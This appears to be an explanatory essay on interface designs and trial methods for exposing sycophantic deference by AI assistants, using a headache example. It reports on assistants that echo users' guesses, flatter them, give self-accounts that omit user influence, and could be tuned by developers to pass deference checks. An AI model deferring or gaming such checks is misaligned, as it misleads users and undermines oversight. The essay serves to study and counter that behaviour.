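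Even an imperfect flag for deference could be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant echoes its user half the time and otherwise judges with 90% accuracy, and that a detector flags 80% of the echoes and 10% of the independent answers. Without the flag, a user who starts out 50% confident in her answer should be 63% confident after the assistant agrees. With it, she should be 52% confident if the agreement is flagged and 78% if it isn't. A working flag should therefore make users trust unflagged agreement more, and a trial should check whether it does.

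Flags can also change behaviour without changing what people notice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), about 150 people in five groups talked to a chatbot that used manipulative "dark patterns". Alerts shown at the relevant moment made people comply less, but did not measurably increase how often they flagged a pattern or their self-reported awareness of the patterns. Warning labels had roughly the reverse effect, changing perceptions more clearly than beliefs. The groups were small, so the study may have missed an increase in awareness.

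### A blind answer beside the personal one

In Sun and Wang's experiment, one participant's chatbot was instructed to take his side. He doubted that its programming was the reason it agreed with him, and wrote, "I think I was making good points". Sun and Wang propose that assistants should signal when they adapt to a user. Jain's team similarly recommends, according to MIT EECS, that models should detect when they are mirroring the user and flag those responses.

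The simplest way to show such mirroring would be to answer every question twice. One copy of the assistant would receive the woman's full message and her stored profile. Another would receive only the symptoms and relevant medical facts, without her guess or earlier complaints about her sinuses. She would then see "With your guess: sinuses" beside "Without your guess: migraine".

Suppose she is 80% sure of her guess, and the assistant again repeats her guess half the time and otherwise judges with 90% accuracy. The two answers will differ 13% of the time, because the assistant's own judgement usually matches her guess. If they differ, there is a 69% chance that she is wrong. If the blind answer agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 97%. In this model, the blind answer contains all the new evidence about her headache, and the personal one shows only how the assistant treats her. An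 interface could therefore show the blind answer first and offer the comparison to those who want it.

Like a blind question she wrote herself, the display could mislead her if the software removed relevant facts or left in a hint such as "sinus pressure". The software would also need to ask each version several times, because the model's answers can vary randomly. If both answers pointed to her sinuses, she might count them as two opinions, although they come from one model.

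Dubois's team tested part of this design by having models rewrite a user's statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic, but the team measured the replies, not what readers came to believe. Memory experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that a blind copy would matter most when the assistant has a stored profile of the user.

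### An automatic reversed-view check

Software could also run the reversed-view test in the background. It would send the assistant the woman's message with "migraine" in place of "sinuses", then report whether the assistant agreed with both versions. A note might read: "The assistant would also have agreed if you had suggested migraine."

This design would expose deference that a blind comparison misses. In the simple model, an assistant that echoes its user half the time would trigger the note on half of all questions, including those where its own judgement matched the user's. The note would mean only that the agreement isn't evidence, but some users would probably take it to mean that they were wrong. The interface should also show the answer the assistant gives when it hasn't seen the user's opinion.

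The software must also choose an opposite view, which is easy for a yes-or-no question but not for a headache with many possible causes. An assistant might resist a far-fetched alternative and still defer to a plausible one. If the software tested only the far-fetched one, the absence of a note would falsely reassure her.

The developer or an outside company could run the check. The developer can test the exact product the woman uses, including its memory and hidden instructions, but the developer also gains from her approval and could adjust the assistant to pass. An outside company has less reason to hide deference. But if it reached the model through the programming interface, it would be testing a different system, one that may defer more or less often than her app does.

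### A note on why the answer changed

Another design would add a note when the assistant changes its answer. If the woman objects to "migraine" and the assistant switches to "sinuses", the note could read "Changed after you mentioned a fever" or "Changed after you repeated your view". This would help users tell whether the assistant had responded to new evidence or deferred to them.

To write the note, the software could give a fresh copy of the assistant her original symptoms and any new facts, without her objections. If the copy's answer was also "sinuses", the new facts would be enough to explain the change. If its answer was still "migraine", her objections probably made the difference. The assistant shouldn't write the note from its own account of its reasoning, which may leave out her influence.

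Deciding what counts as evidence is difficult, and the Pander Score's AI judges and human raters disagreed about it. If a note presented a bare assertion as evidence, a change made out of deference would look justified.

Naveed and Fain tested a related rule without a note. They instructed an "objective" assistant to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. It was more accurate under pressure than the ordinary assistant but less popular, and it made no significant difference to how often participants changed their opinions. A note might make such firmness easier to accept by explaining it, or people might be even more annoyed to read that they had offered no evidence.

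### What the assistant assumes about the user

An interface could also display what the assistant has assumed about the user. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues which found that assumptions about the user drive sycophancy. Models often leave these assumptions unstated, but researchers can elicit them. The most common is that the user wants validation.

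In the version Kumar's team used, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1 before it replies: how much the user seeks validation, how likely she is to be right, how much she knows that the model doesn't, and how much she wants an objective answer. An interface could turn these scores into a sentence such as "I assumed you wanted reassurance", with a button to correct it. The woman might then discover that her worried tone, rather than her symptoms, had shaped the reply.

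But a stated assumption doesn't show how the model acted on it. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of a model on documents that described AI users as exploitative. This version was more likely to assume that users wanted validation, yet its replies to 300 requests for advice were the least sycophantic of any version tested. A user who judged the versions by their assumptions would have suspected the wrong one. Like other accounts that models give of themselves, a stated assumption may also be made up after the fact. Displaying assumptions is therefore better for correcting misunderstandings than for detecting deference.

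Sun and Wang suggest letting users set how far an assistant adapts to their opinions. Many might set it high. In one experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The participants were discussing personal matters and might have chosen differently for a medical question. Conlon and Schwardmann also found little evidence that users' choices push developers towards more distorting sycophancy. Even so, a setting that users have to switch on would leave many unprotected.

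### Two-sided answers and stated uncertainty

An assistant could be required to give the best case against the user's view in every reply. This targets the one-sidedness that Cheng and colleagues found in replies that agreed with users about quarrels. For the headache, the assistant would have to say which of her symptoms fit migraine and what would distinguish migraine from the condition she suspects, and she could check some of that herself.

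Sun and Wang's experiment provides weak evidence that chatbots reinforce ordinary people's existing views less often when they present both sides than when they agree with the user. With a neutral tone, conversations reinforced the initial attitude to driverless cars of 72.9% of participants whose chatbot took their side and 57.1% of those whose chatbot kept presenting both sides. With a complimentary tone, the figures were 67.9% and 60.4%. The groups had only about 56 people each and the analysis was exploratory, so the differences could be due to chance. In Palod's experiment, explanations that argued both for and against an answer also reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers.

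A debate between two copies of the assistant would go further, because each could attack the other's case. It would put the woman in something like Goldman's original situation, except that the same model would argue both sides. If it were given her opinion, it might argue her side more persuasively, so the software should hide her view from both copies. The software also should not present the two sides as equally strong when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one.

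Requiring the assistant to state its uncertainty as a number could also help, because deference is easier to catch in a number than in a change from "possible" to "very likely". The woman could compare the 80% it gives after hearing her guess with the 55% it gives when it doesn't know her guess. Without that comparison, the number may be deferential too, like the confidence levels chatbots expressed in *AI Pandering*. An exact figure that has moved towards the user's view could be more misleading than a vague phrase, because it looks like the result of a calculation.

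### Committing first, and questions instead of validation

An interface could ask a user to record her guess and her confidence in it before she sees an answer. After the conversation, it would show her how much her confidence had changed and ask what new fact had changed it. If she had gone from 60% to 85% and could name only the assistant's agreement, she would have reason to reconsider.

The software must hide the user's recorded choice from the assistant, because telling an assistant that a choice is settled tends to cause the deference the design is meant to expose. Committing to a guess might make the user more reluctant to abandon it.

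Several experiments, including Carro's and Conlon and Schwardmann's, have asked people for a first judgement as a baseline for measuring change. They didn't compare people who committed to a judgement first with people who hadn't, so they can't show whether committing helps. *AI Watchdog* tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think, and found no increase in participants' awareness of manipulation.

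Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants could act more like interviewers, helping users reason through a situation before validating anything. In the headache example, this could produce better evidence as well as less flattery. An assistant that asked whether light makes the pain worse might learn about a symptom the woman hadn't thought to mention. But questions can also lead her towards her own theory, for example if they are all about congestion. And an assistant that only asks questions reveals little about whether its eventual verdict will be independent.

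Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or an unmodified popular model. People with the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. People with the validating one enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the validating one. People can feel that they have learned more without judging more accurately, and relationship problems rarely have a known answer to check their judgment against. The result supports using challenging questions to make people think, but leaves open whether such questions help people recognise deference.

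### What an adequate trial would measure

In most of these experiments, every participant talks to a flattering or manipulative chatbot, so a design that makes people distrust everything looks as good as one that helps them tell good answers from bad. A better trial would include both agreement that the assistant would have given anyway and agreement that it gave only because of the user's view. Researchers could sort an ordinary assistant's replies into these groups by first asking it each question without revealing the user's view.

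The table shows why both kinds matter, using invented figures for two designs.

| Interface | Users accept independent agreement | Users accept deferential agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Design A | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Design B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Users of design A accept less deferential agreement than users of design B, but they also reject much of the good advice, all of which B's users keep. A trial that included only deferential agreement would not measure that loss and would favour A. In Kim's experiment, links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, which shows that an interface can have an effect like B's on accuracy.

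A trial of these designs should use questions that researchers can check but participants can't. Participants would state their confidence before and after each reply, so that researchers could compare the change with what the evidence justified. Scoring only whether participants ended up right would reward some of them for luck, because a deferential answer may happen to be true. The trial should also include replies that disagree with the user, to test whether a design makes people ignore useful objections.

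Tests of any design with flags should include a group that sees the same number of flags placed at random. If random flags worked as well as real ones, the benefit would come from general suspicion rather than the information in the flags.

Researchers could also ask people how sycophantic the assistant seemed. Yu and Rau (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire for this in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, and participants' ratings rose as intended across five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as validation increased, so a cold assistant and a fawning one could receive the same trust score. The questionnaire would show whether people noticed flattery, but a trial would still have to measure their beliefs separately.

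Such a trial would need many participants. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Researchers would have to compare two such differences to find out whether an interface affects trust in deferential agreement more than trust in independent agreement. Detecting a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between them would take about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in total. The trial could use fewer people if each judged many replies. Running it for several weeks would also show whether people stop noticing the flags.
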